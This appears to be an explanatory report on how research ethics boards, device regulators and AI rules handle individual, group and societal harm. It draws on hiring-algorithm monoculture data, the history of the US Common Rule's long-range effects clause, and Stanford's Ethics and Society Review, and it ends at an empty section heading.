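# Individual and societal harm in the review of research, medical devices and AI

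## Harm to individuals, to groups and to society

Many activities that can hurt people go through review before they start, or before a product reaches the market. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve much of the research on human subjects, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Other agencies study the environmental effects of large projects or supervise banks. Review of artificial intelligence is newer. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that build and use AI systems, and several AI companies test their most capable models under safety policies they wrote themselves.

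Each body that reviews research, medical devices or AI has a remit that sets out what it may or must consider. The remit usually covers harm to identifiable people, such as a patient whose implant fails or a volunteer whose medical records leak, but often leaves out effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs or less reliable public information. Whether that boundary makes sense depends partly on what "society as a whole" means, and on whether harm to society is more than the sum of harms to individuals.

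### Three kinds of harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha sorts harms in a way that fits these remits well. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and she classifies harms by whose interest it is. In individual harm, the interest belongs to an identifiable person. In what she calls collective harm, it belongs to each member of a group, and the harm to the group is the sum of the harms to its members. In societal harm, it belongs to society at large, and the harm is more than the sum of harms to individuals. Because only wrongful setbacks count as harm, anyone who applies the definition has to judge fairness as well as consequences. For example, an applicant who loses a job to a better candidate has had a setback but has not suffered harm in this sense.

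Smuha's example is a biased facial recognition system, but a hiring tool is an equally good example, and there is unusually good data on one. The company pymetrics sold employers a screening service in which applicants play short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, and the model marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, the models marked about 42% of applications "do not recommend", and recruiters were unlikely to consider those further.

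If the model rejects a capable applicant because of some quirk in how she plays the games, that is individual harm. It is the hardest of the three kinds of harm to demonstrate here, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good any applicant was and so could not show that the model had misjudged a particular person. The applicant knows even less, since she sees only the rejection. Smuha calls this the knowledge gap problem.

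Harm to a group is easier to see. US regulators look for "adverse impact", where a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Among the positions with enough data to test, 10.6% had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have got through, though nobody can identify which ones. Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law.

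Research ethicists use "group harm" in a slightly wider sense than Smuha's sum of individual harms. For *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research*, Beskow, Hammack and Brelsford (2018) interviewed 60 experts about a hypothetical study of the genes and health records of a million Americans. One expert described harm "to the groups of which the participant may be a member", and many brought up the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona. Between 1990 and 1994, researchers at Arizona State University collected DNA samples from about 400 members of the tribe for a project on diabetes. According to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*, they also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration. The university's IRB had approved the schizophrenia research, but participants alleged that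 nobody had made this clear to them. The tribe sued in 2004 and received compensation and the return of the samples in a 2010 settlement.

Group harm is harm to people as members of a group, whether or not they took part in the activity under review. For example, a finding about inbreeding in a small tribe affects members who never gave a sample. The hiring tool could also cause group harm if an employer noticed that Black applicants scored lower and drew conclusions about Black people who had never played the games.

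Societal harm is harder to define. Smuha argues that everyone, whatever their skin colour, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and that a biased system damages this interest even for people it will never assess. By the same reasoning, a retired person has an interest in fair hiring. She also distinguishes the harm political manipulation does to the voter whom a campaign profiles and targets from the harm it does to everyone who has to live with the election result.

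Harm to society remains a distinct category even though the interests it affects seem to belong to individuals, all of them at once. Nobody can have a fair labour market or an honest election on their own, so no single complaint covers the loss of one, and compensating the people who complained would not restore it.

### Three ways in which effects aggregate

Societal harm differs from a large number of individual harms in how the effects of many uses combine.

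Some effects add up across individuals. Suppose a product has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring each user, and 10 million people use it. The expected number of injuries is 10,000,000 × 1/100,000, or 100. If the injuries are independent of each other, the standard deviation is about 10 and the real count will probably be between 80 and 120. If they share a cause, such as a faulty software update, the expected number is still 100 but the real count could be close to zero or in the thousands. Reviewers can calculate all this in an ordinary product review from the injury rate, the number of users and some idea of what the failures have in common. However large the total gets, it still consists of injuries to individual people. The 11,513 missing recommendations are a total of the same sort.

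Other effects interact, so a use that is harmless alone becomes harmful when everyone adopts it. If ten employers each reject 42% of applicants and judge independently, someone who applies to all ten has a 0.42¹⁰ chance of being rejected by all of them, or roughly 1 in 6,000. If all ten use one identical model, the chance is 42%. A reviewer who inspected the employers one at a time would find no difference, because each rejects 42% of applicants in both cases.

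The pymetrics data fall between those extremes. Most employers had their own models, but the models drew on largely the same games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, more than the positions' separate rejection rates would predict. Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, and there the rejections looked independent. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks instead of screening results. The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, an applicant would need about 25 applications, compared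 with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the usual complaint against employers sharing a hiring algorithm fails. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, though perhaps different people. Once one firm has hired its first choice, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. They take loss of information more seriously. In an earlier model by Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg, two firms can each switch from a private algorithm to a more accurate shared one. Each firm does better by switching, whatever the other does, but the average quality of the people hired can be higher if neither switches, because two independent judgements carry more information than one. An algorithm that combined many others might avoid the loss, if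 it can be made to work in practice.

The fixed-jobs argument seems to rebut the claim that shared algorithms cause unemployment, but it doesn't resolve the information problem. That problem is a fairly pure societal effect, because the labour market gets worse at matching people to jobs even though each firm made a sensible choice. Paz (2025) argues more generally, in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, that interactions between models, data practices and incentives can cause harm even when none of them is a problem in isolation. That paper is a short policy argument without data of its own, so the hiring studies are better evidence.

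A technology can also change the rules or institutions people live under. Smuha's example is a public authority that uses AI to help decide welfare claims or detect tax fraud. The designers' choices determine how a legal rule applies, often without anyone outside seeing it, and the official who signs the decision may not know enough to question the output. Even if most of the decisions are right, citizens, including those who never claim a benefit, have lost an official who can really answer for those decisions. Something similar would happen in hiring if most large employers adopted the same games. Doing well at them would become a condition of having a career, without any legislature having voted for it. Because this kind of harm has no injury rate to multiply, a reviewer would have to compare two ways of running an institution, and people disagree about that for political as well as factual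 reasons.

### Four choices that fix a remit

Whoever writes a remit has to decide which of these harms it covers. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes five tasks that the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin set for any regulator that works by assessing risk. One is to define who or what is at risk. EU meat safety rules, for instance, are meant to protect public health, so they concentrate on bacteria such as salmonella. Later sections compare research, medical devices, banks and AI on the four choices that matter most in these cases.

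An IRB might consider harm only to the people enrolled in a study, or also to their relatives and neighbours, or to everyone who shares their ancestry. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research with human subjects, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs identify and try to minimise research risks to living people who are not subjects. This recommendation covers more people, but it still treats them as individuals rather than as groups. One of the ethicists whom Beskow and colleagues interviewed said that IRBs do not consistently pay attention to group harm.

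Remits also differ in how directly a harm must follow from the activity under review, without further decisions in between (causal proximity). For example, the pymetrics model might mark an applicant "do not recommend", and a recruiter might then decide not to read her application. She might stay unemployed, run down her savings, become less healthy and eventually stop looking for work. A reviewer could stop counting harms at any of these steps. Under US research rules, IRBs should stop early and not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings as research risks.

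A decent reason for stopping early is that it is hard to show which product, firm or decision caused a given harm. Smuha explains why this is so hard for societal harm. Such harm tends to appear late, and it usually takes many repetitions of a practice, each of which has little effect. It also involves "many hands": several components interact within one system, several people in the organisation that uses it contribute to the result, and several organisations use the same system.

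The unit of review can be a study, a product, a firm or a whole sector, and a larger unit is not always better for catching effects on society. Across all the pymetrics applications in the hiring data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above four-fifths. The adverse impact appears only when each position is analysed separately, and repeated rejection appears only when someone links the same person's results across employers. New York City's guidance on its hiring-algorithm law seems to let auditors merge data from many employers, so an audit could miss both. Smuha made a related complaint about the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, under which the risk of each system would be judged in isolation, without the cumulative effects of widespread use.

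A review body may count benefits to society but leave out harms to society, and this is the choice that is easiest to overlook. Under the Common Rule, the US regulation on human-subjects research, an IRB weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result" (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). The test therefore includes benefits to society but not harms to it. Many of the experts interviewed by Beskow and colleagues reasoned in much the same way, weighing a small risk to each participant against a large gain for everyone. A hiring tool would do rather well under such a test, because faster and more consistent hiring across the economy would count in its favor, while the only harms counted against it would be those to applicants who could show that it had wronged them.

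### Why general-purpose AI strains these remits

Unlike the pymetrics models, which did one job, a general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish a model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Another company can put the same model in its customer service chatbot, or a developer can train a general model further on medical scans.

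Product review normally relies on a product having a single intended use and a single responsible firm, and general-purpose AI has neither. Without a single intended use, a reviewer has no obvious group of users and no injury rate to apply to them. Testing before release is of limited help, because the results do not reliably predict how a system performs in real settings. There is also no single firm to hold responsible when, for example, a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot that its developer never sold as a hiring tool. The developer may not know about this use, and the recruiter cannot inspect the model. If an applicant is harmed, the developer and the recruiter can each argue with some justification that the other made the decision that mattered.

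Interaction effects could also get worse. An employer who leaves pymetrics for a competitor stops using its models, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that models from different companies can still reject the same people, particularly when they share components such as training data or an underlying model. A general-purpose model is such a component. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, including effects on the labour market (the EU AI Act gives the term a different, legal meaning). A review of one employer's chatbot would not detect these risks. A review of the developer might, but the developer makes none of the hiring decisions.

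## The "long-range effects" rule in US research ethics

One sentence of the US Common Rule bars ethics committees from weighing many of the harms that research could cause. The sentence has hardly changed since 1981. It was written while the federal government was debating whether ethics committees should review social policy experiments, and it now limits how they can review research on AI.

### What an IRB weighs

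An IRB reads the plan for a study and can approve it, ask for changes or turn it down. In the regulation behind today's system, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 1981) required each board to have at least five members, including one with mainly non-scientific concerns and one with no other connection to the institution. Among other things, the members check that researchers choose subjects fairly, obtain informed consent and protect privacy.

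Institutional review boards (IRBs) also weigh the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the expected knowledge. Under the paragraph of the Common Rule that sets this test (section 46.111(a)(2) in the eCFR), an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" from a study among the risks it is responsible for. The regulation gives one example, "the possible effects of the research on public policy".

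Reviewers therefore look further ahead for benefits than for risks. Knowledge is important mainly because someone will eventually apply it, so an IRB that counts important knowledge in a study's favor is already considering its long-range benefits, but not its long-range risks.

Suppose a university wants to develop a program that picks out patients who need extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined such a program in 2019 and found that it used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for medical need. Less had been spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated how ill they were. *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm* (Doerr and Meeder, 2022) reports that correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

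If an IRB had reviewed the development of such a program, it would have weighed better targeting of care against a small privacy risk to the people whose records trained the program. It would not have considered the harm to patients whom the finished program passed over, because that harm came from applying the results of the research.

### The Georgia co-payment case

In September 1975 the state of Georgia asked the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the forerunner of HHS, for permission to run an experiment on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Georgia wanted to charge recipients for services that the law made free, to see whether small charges would deter them from seeking care they only marginally needed. Most doctor visits would cost $2, and a hospital stay would cost half of what the state paid for the first day, up to $25.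 Georgia certified that the project involved no human subjects, HEW accepted this, and Medicaid recipients sued.

HEW sent only the project's surveys of doctors and patients to an IRB, because questions about attitudes might cause shame or embarrassment. It argued that the charges were only a financial burden, which the research rules did not cover. In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia found that this distinction "defies logic". An HEW official had defined a human subject as someone "deliberately and personally imposed upon", and a charge that made a poor family choose between medical care and other basic needs fitted that description. On 14 June the court gave the state 45 days to put the charges through IRB review or stop them. It left the IRB to decide whether the charges placed anyone "at risk".

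Ten days later HEW's secretary, David Mathews, the defendant in the case, signed the *Secretary's Interpretation of “Subject at Risk”* (1976), a notice that largely settled the question in the department's favour. He wrote that the department had never intended the rules to protect people from the effects of research on social or economic changes, and that co-payments, work requirements and lower welfare benefits would not put anyone "at risk". He judged risk against the daily life of the average American, who has to work and to pay something towards medical care. That is an odd standard for an experiment on people poor enough to qualify for Medicaid. In February the court had accepted that some recipients might eat less or go without less essential treatment to pay.

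The notice does not mention the lawsuit, and it deals with a different kind of harm from today's clause. A Medicaid patient who skipped a doctor's visit because of the $2 charge would suffer during the experiment and because of it, whereas the clause concerns the effects of later using the findings. Both keep IRBs from judging social policy.

### From the National Commission to the 1983 exemption

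The clause came from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress created in 1974. HEW published the commission's recommendations as *Institutional Review Boards* (1978). The commission wanted IRBs to consider only the risks and benefits that "may result from the conduct of the research", and it excluded long-range effects from their review. Its example of such effects, those on public policy "affecting a segment of the population", was slightly fuller than the one in the current rule.

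In the second half of the sentence, the commission added that long-range consequences might be relevant when an institution decided, as a matter of policy, whether it wanted the research done there, and that the IRB could advise the institution. The commission therefore considered these effects the institution's concern.

This may explain an apparent conflict with the Belmont Report, the same commission's statement of ethical principles. In a passage that SACHRP quotes, the commission wrote that the risks and benefits of research may affect subjects, their families and "society at large", and that those affecting the immediate subject "will normally carry special weight". Effects on families and society therefore carry some weight too. Doerr and Meeder think the clause and the Belmont principles conflict, but the two are easier to reconcile if the principles apply to everyone involved in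 research and the IRB is responsible for only part of applying them.

HEW proposed new regulations in August 1979 and received more than 500 comments on them and the commission's report. In its final rule, HHS reported that a few commentators found the long-range effects clause unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others agreed with it. Many more objected to a different requirement, that IRBs judge whether a study's methods were appropriate. They argued that this could subvert academic freedom, and the department withdrew the requirement.

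In its reply on the clause, the department repeated that IRBs should consider the conduct of research and not its long-range effects on public policy, and gave no reason beyond its general agreement with the commission. The final regulation also left out the commission's remark about institutions. An institution could still refuse to host a study that its IRB had approved, but nothing in the clause prompted it to consider long-range effects. Neither the commission's comment on the clause nor the department's reply mentions the Georgia case.

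A separate rule exempted experiments on benefit programmes from IRB review. According to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*, one alternative in the 1979 proposal would have exempted large-scale research on the effects of proposed social or economic change. The 1981 rule kept benefit experiments under review, but HHS's *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects* (1983) exempted them. The department argued that state and federal officials already examined these projects closely, and that eligibility rules and benefit levels were outside IRB members' expertise.

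Most of the roughly 50 comments came from advocacy groups, and most opposed the exemption. Some cited the Georgia case. HHS answered that the court had only interpreted the rules in force at the time and had not found that the co-payments put anyone at risk.

The President's Commission, a later federal body on research ethics, raised a more awkward objection. It pointed out that officials' review duplicated an IRB's only if some of the reviewers were independent of the programme, and it proposed keeping IRB review for studies that reduced people's benefits. HHS refused because many, perhaps most, of the projects could be construed as reducing benefits in some way. If so, the narrower exemption would have been nearly useless to the department, but that hardly showed that recipients needed less protection.

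As a safeguard, HHS required each participant's written consent if the secretary decided that an exempt project endangered participants' physical, mental or emotional well-being. A separate waiver in March 1982 had already exempted Medicaid co-payment experiments from IRB review, so a repeat of Georgia's project would no longer have needed it.

### Causal proximity

The clause leaves much undefined, including how distant an effect must be to count as "long-range". SACHRP offered an answer in March 2022, while considering people who are not subjects of a study but may be harmed by it. The US government had set a strong precedent for taking such people seriously when, from 1975, it made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from men in the Public Health Service's study at Tuskegee.

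SACHRP proposed that IRBs describe a risk to such people in four ways:

- Probability is how likely the harm is.
- Magnitude is how severe or extensive it would be.
- Foreseeability is whether reviewers could reasonably anticipate it, for example from earlier studies. An unlikely harm can be foreseeable, and a common one can come as a surprise.
- Causal proximity is how directly the harm follows from the research.

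IRBs would consider only risks greater than those of ordinary life. They would include the direct effects of conducting or publishing a study, on communities as well as individuals, but exclude indirect consequences. SACHRP called the long-range effects clause a "useful boundary" for this purpose.

| Study | Harm an IRB should consider | Harm too remote to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers expose a subject to an infectious agent | A relative in close contact becomes seriously ill | The relative has a rare toxic reaction to an off-label treatment for the infection |
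| Researchers investigate a cluster of adolescent suicides | Publication reveals private information and adds to a community's stigma | Insurers deny life insurance to the families |
| Researchers study aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders | The study stigmatises the families of young offenders | Authorities put such families under surveillance or force them into prevention programmes |

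The study of younger brothers is the most useful of these because it involves public policy. SACHRP based it on real research, published in 1997, that tested whether a neurochemical measure could predict violent behaviour. Stigma is fairly easy to foresee, could seriously harm a child, and might follow directly from the study or its publication. It would affect families who never took part, since a neighbour who reads about the study may think differently of any boy whose brother has a criminal record. An IRB can act to reduce this risk, for instance by asking the researchers to change the design or present the results more carefully.

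Suppose that a state government uses the findings to justify placing offenders' brothers in programmes resembling boot camps. This could be worse for the boys than stigma. The harm is foreseeable, since SACHRP raised the possibility itself, though it called it speculative and contingent. Its probability is hard to estimate but presumably low for any single study. The harm is ruled out for lack of causal proximity, because officials would first have to decide to adopt the policy.

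This example relies mainly on causal proximity, which is a less clear test than it looks. Stigma also depends on other people's decisions, since neighbours and teachers have to read the findings and act on them. The knowledge is valuable largely because someone might use it to prevent violence, which would require officials to make much the same sort of decision as adopting the boot-camp policy. An IRB that follows both the regulation and SACHRP would count the successful prevention programme as part of the importance of the knowledge, but would not count the oppressive one.

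A better argument for the test is that the harms it counts are roughly the ones an IRB can reduce. The board can reduce stigma by changing the study, but it can prevent a bad policy only by stopping the study, which would also prevent any good policies that might have come from it. But the test also excludes some nearly certain harms. In another of SACHRP's examples, half the participants in a surgical trial face a long recovery, which will probably affect all their families in some way. SACHRP regarded the resulting distress and lost work as remote because they depend on each family's circumstances.

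National guidelines elsewhere differ in which risks they ask committees to consider. The 2018 version of Canada's policy, quoted by SACHRP, recognises that research in fields such as genetics and sociology can carry risks for whole communities or societies as well as individuals. This is broader than the US wording, but the passage includes no method for weighing those interests. SACHRP also quoted a 2018 Australian passage on transplanting animal organs or tissue into people. Australian committees must consider unknown risks to public safety and whether the research should go ahead despite them, because an animal disease could spread from the patient to others with catastrophic results. This risk is societal in scale, but it arises from doing the research rather than applying its findings, so the US clause would not obviously exclude it.

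### Why most AI research escapes review

SACHRP returned to the clause seven months later, in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It describes how the Common Rule would apply to an AI project in several stages, any of which can end serious review of the project.

Many projects never get an IRB's full attention because they reuse data collected for another purpose, such as medical records or social media posts. The Common Rule exempts much of this reuse if the data are public, if the researchers cannot readily tell whose data they are, or if certain privacy laws already apply. SACHRP doubted that these conditions still protect people, because combining several datasets may make it possible to identify people who could not be identified from any one of them.

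The remaining projects would probably count as minimal risk, on the grounds that data collection is now part of everyday life. They would qualify for faster review and probably for a waiver of informed consent. Comparing risks and benefits would offer little protection, since the recorded risk would be minimal. SACHRP expected most IRBs to read the long-range effects clause as ruling out any protection against group harm from profiling or reinforcing existing bias.

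Some developers can also argue that collecting data to train or test an algorithm is not "research", because it is not meant to produce generalisable knowledge. SACHRP accepted this argument only for an algorithm that will never leave its original dataset. It argued that a tool for use on other people resembles a new diagnostic test and should get the same oversight. Elisa Hurley, executive director of the research ethics organisation PRIM&R, pointed out in its *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* that companies using their own data often fall outside the regulations. The Common Rule governs federally funded research, although Doerr and Meeder note that states such as Maryland and New York apply it more widely.

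SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved. It also thought the most important harms fall on groups. Someone whose record is one of millions in a training set mainly risks being identified. The people the finished system assesses face greater risks, and they may not be in the data. Because the data reflect past practice, the system can entrench differences between groups or make them look scientifically justified. Protecting group members individually works poorly because a decision is hard to contest when nobody can explain how the system reached it.

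SACHRP found the same imbalance in the rules on informed consent. Researchers must tell prospective subjects about a study's benefits to them "or to others", but need only disclose the foreseeable risks that the subjects themselves face. This favors AI research, because consent forms list its benefits to others but not its harms to them.

This reading of the regulation was more critical than the one in March, when the committee had found the clause useful. Yet SACHRP did not propose that IRBs start weighing long-range effects. It reasoned that many of the harms extend far beyond one institution, and that leaving them to each institution would give some people much better protection than others. It asked the HHS secretary to set up discussions about the interests of affected groups, and then to issue guidance so that the department would consider harms and benefits to those groups when deciding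 which AI projects to fund. That would shift responsibility for considering these effects from the IRB to the funder, much as the National Commission had once shifted it to the institution. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which SACHRP listed as a useful model, also works through funding.

Even this opinion is mostly about group harm. SACHRP came closest to societal harm when it warned that AI might draw public resources away from addressing the root causes of disease and marginalisation. It did not discuss jobs, public knowledge or political power.

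### Arguments over the clause

Defenders of the clause say that long-range effects are too speculative to review. In the second part of her PRIM&R post, Hurley answers by drawing on the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who told SACHRP that AI uses data from the past to make the future look the same. If a developer trains a hiring or healthcare tool on data from an unequal society, it is easy to predict that the tool will reproduce the inequality. This argument is convincing for a tool with a known use, but less so for a general method that other people might put to hundreds of uses, most of which the researcher has never thought of.

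Deliberate misuse is harder to classify. Hurley's first post discusses a 2017 study that claimed its algorithm could recognise sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Critics feared that repressive governments would use such technology against gay people. That harm is foreseeable and grave, but it would probably be too remote under SACHRP's test, because a government would have to choose to inflict it.

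A more practical objection is that IRBs lack the expertise. In 1981 many commentators doubted that IRBs could judge scientific merit, let alone social consequences, and the department relied on a similar point in 1983. More expertise would not resolve disagreements about what counts as harm. A reader who replied to Hurley recalled a PRIM&R meeting at which it became clear that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. Two competent boards could therefore agree on a study's probable effects and still reach opposite decisions. Doerr and Meeder want people who have experienced group harm to help decide how IRBs should handle it, and they warn against paternalism. Their involvement might help a board understand a harm, but the board would still have to decide what to do when the public disagrees about whether something is a harm.

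The same reader, who wanted IRBs to consider downstream effects, suggested a way around the clause. IRBs must assess the importance of the expected knowledge, so if a study would foreseeably result in people losing benefits or going to prison, the board could treat that importance as low or even negative. The text does not plainly forbid this, since the clause mentions only risks. But if IRBs could always subtract long-range harm from the value of knowledge, telling them to leave it out of the risks would have almost no effect. The argument works better for flawed studies. A board that noticed the spending measure in the healthcare program could reasonably conclude that the study would produce misleading knowledge, without predicting its effects on society.

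The most principled defence of the rule is academic freedom. Hurley describes a long-standing view that scientists should be free to ask the questions they want, even though someone may misuse the answers. She notes that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) already makes an exception by overseeing "dual use" research, whose results could be used for harm as well as good. She also argues that because research depends on public money and goodwill, it is fair to expect researchers to consider the consequences of their work and take some responsibility for them. That seems right, but it is a stronger argument for asking researchers to consider consequences than for letting a committee stop a study because of them.

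Doerr and Meeder suspect that a fear of blocked research motivated the clause from the start. They infer from reports and interviews with members of the National Commission that researchers worried about reviewers disallowing vital work out of concern for the public good. Their evidence is rather thin. They quote one member, Albert Jonsen, who said that strengthening the commission's principle of justice might make "a community good" the justification for research, which he called a slippery slope. They acknowledge that Jonsen was not talking about the clause. He also appears to have had the opposite worry, that too much research would be justified by its benefits to the community, which IRBs still count.

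The last worry is "mission creep", in which IRBs take on so many tasks that they neglect research subjects. SACHRP acknowledged that boards already get drawn into matters such as financial conflicts of interest and ethics training. It did not accept this as an excuse for ignoring people outside a study, but it limited its own proposal to harms that the research causes fairly directly.

Nobody knows how much difference the clause makes in practice. Doerr and Meeder report that some research ethics professionals treat it as an absolute ban, while others think "should not" is weaker than "cannot" and allow limited discussion of group harm. Their evidence is their own experience, conversations with colleagues and occasional arguments at conferences, and they call for a survey of IRBs. SACHRP's prediction about how most IRBs would interpret the clause was not based on a survey either.

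### The rule and its advisers since 2025

The regulation has not changed. In June 2026 its online edition, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, still listed the January 2017 revision as the source of the Common Rule.

HHS, however, terminated SACHRP, a committee of expert volunteers that had advised the government since 2003, effective 31 March 2025 (Bourque and Hesse, 2025, *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*). It was one of 77 advisory boards that the department disbanded that year, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The federal office that oversees IRBs also shrank to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. IRBs can still consult SACHRP's two non-binding opinions from 2022, but the committee can no longer update them as AI research changes.

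## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, four professors at Stanford set up a board to review the harms that the Common Rule excludes from IRB review. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) considers what could happen to society after an AI research project ends and other people use its results. Because the founders published data on its first year, the ESR is a good test of whether a research board can review societal harm.

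The idea came from an email after the philosopher Debra Satz and the computer scientist Michael Bernstein had worked together on an unsuccessful grant application. Satz remarked that IRBs dealt with risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Bernstein recounts this in *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences. He brought in the political scientist Margaret Levi, and they pitched the idea to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which had grants to award. HAI's leaders put them in touch with the fourth founder, the bioethicist David Magnus.

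### From application to funding

HAI ran two competitions, one for a few large grants to big teams and one for many small "seed" grants. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review fitted into both.

Applicants add a statement of a page or more to their proposal, describing the main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to people elsewhere in the world. For each risk, they name a principle that researchers in their field should follow and say how their project will follow it. For example, a team whose healthcare algorithm might be biased against Black patients could adopt the principle that all such algorithms need an audit, and promise to collect the data for one. The founders added the requirement to name principles and apply them in the project's design after early applicants listed risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely.

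HAI judges scientific merit first and sends the panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from another. The first panel drew on nine departments, including anthropology, history, medicine and computer science. Each reader writes comments and gives a score for concern from 1 to 5, which the applicants never see. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most.

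Researchers with low-risk projects receive the comments and do not have to do anything more. The others must reply, and may have several exchanges with the chairs before the board sends HAI its recommendation. HAI releases the money only after receiving the recommendation. The board can recommend against a project, but HAI makes the final decision.

The *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the founders' instructions for applicants at Stanford University, separates the board's work from the IRB's mainly by time. The IRB deals with participants' pay and privacy during a study, while the ESR deals with wages, jobs and privacy after the technology leaves the lab. The ESR's remit therefore explicitly includes job losses, which an IRB may not count as a research risk.

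### Why the founders used grant money

Checklists and voluntary ethics advice reach only researchers who already care enough to use them. A conference can make everyone answer questions about their work's effects on society, but by then the research is finished. A grant competition reaches every applicant while they can still change the design of their research. Bernstein told Stanford HAI that internal funding was the "one point of leverage" available.

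The founders kept the board separate from the IRB partly because of the long-range effects clause, and partly because Stanford's IRB does not treat research on an algorithm as research on human subjects, so it does not review most AI projects. They also wanted to avoid the regulations that fix much of an IRB's procedure, which they thought could produce the appearance of ethical behaviour without the substance. Being outside these regulations lets the board rewrite its questions every year, but no regulation obliges HAI to follow the board's advice or keep the board running.

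Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom because it is tied to one funder, so researchers can still pursue a project with other money. That is a fair answer, but it also means that a team can avoid the review by finding other funding.

### The first year

The board reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 seed grants, three of which went through more than one extra round. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several. This could mean that the researchers fixed the problems or that the board was too lenient, and the cases Bernstein and colleagues describe suggest some of each.

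The most relevant case is a large project to build AI tutors for use online and in schools. The applicants wrote that they designed their tools to "force-multiply teachers", and would offer fully automated teaching only where no human teacher was available. The panel asked what in the design would make the system more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them. It also asked which students the data would represent, and whether a tutor trained to keep students enrolled would learn to focus on those least likely to drop out and neglect poorer students.

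On jobs, the researchers cited evidence that teaching was among the occupations AI was least likely to displace, and promised to design the system for use with a teacher in the room. They also promised to test it with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equity. The panel accepted these answers.

The promise about teachers changes the design in a way that no IRB would have asked for, but it binds only this team. A company could build on the published research and leave the teacher out, and a school district short of money could buy its product. The effect on teachers' jobs depends on many such decisions, and the panel influenced only the first.

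Other commitments were weaker. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work recognised that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance. After two exchanges with the board, the team agreed to explain in every paper from the project the privacy features of its design and why they mattered. Panel members reviewing a remote sensing project observed that merely naming the possibility of misuse "does not carry teeth", but they let the proposal through without asking for a reply.

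Bernstein and colleagues also sorted the risks in the 35 seed-grant proposals by theme. The table lists the six most common themes, and its last column gives the number of risks that the panel raised but the applicants had not.

| Risk | Named by applicants | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Data, participants or intended users are unrepresentative | 18 | 6 |
| Risks to participants, which are the IRB's job | 14 | 6 |
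| Affected people have too little say in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Someone deliberately misuses the technology | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society, such as job losses from automation | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel found something new in 26 of the 35 projects, including 18 of the 25 that it passed without further questions. This is the best evidence that outside readers add something. However, the panel suggested specific ways of reducing a risk in only six projects.

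The board was created to consider effects on society, but it spent much of its time on groups and datasets. In 14 statements, applicants raised risks to their own participants, which they were supposed to leave to the IRB. The board probably focused on groups and datasets partly because it reviews one project at a time. A reader can spot a skewed dataset in a single proposal, but an effect on the labour market depends on what many other researchers and companies do. The line between group and societal harm is also blurred in practice. Bernstein and colleagues give job loss from automation as their example of harm to society, but the instructions for applicants list teachers' job losses under harm to subgroups.

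### What participants said, and what nobody measured

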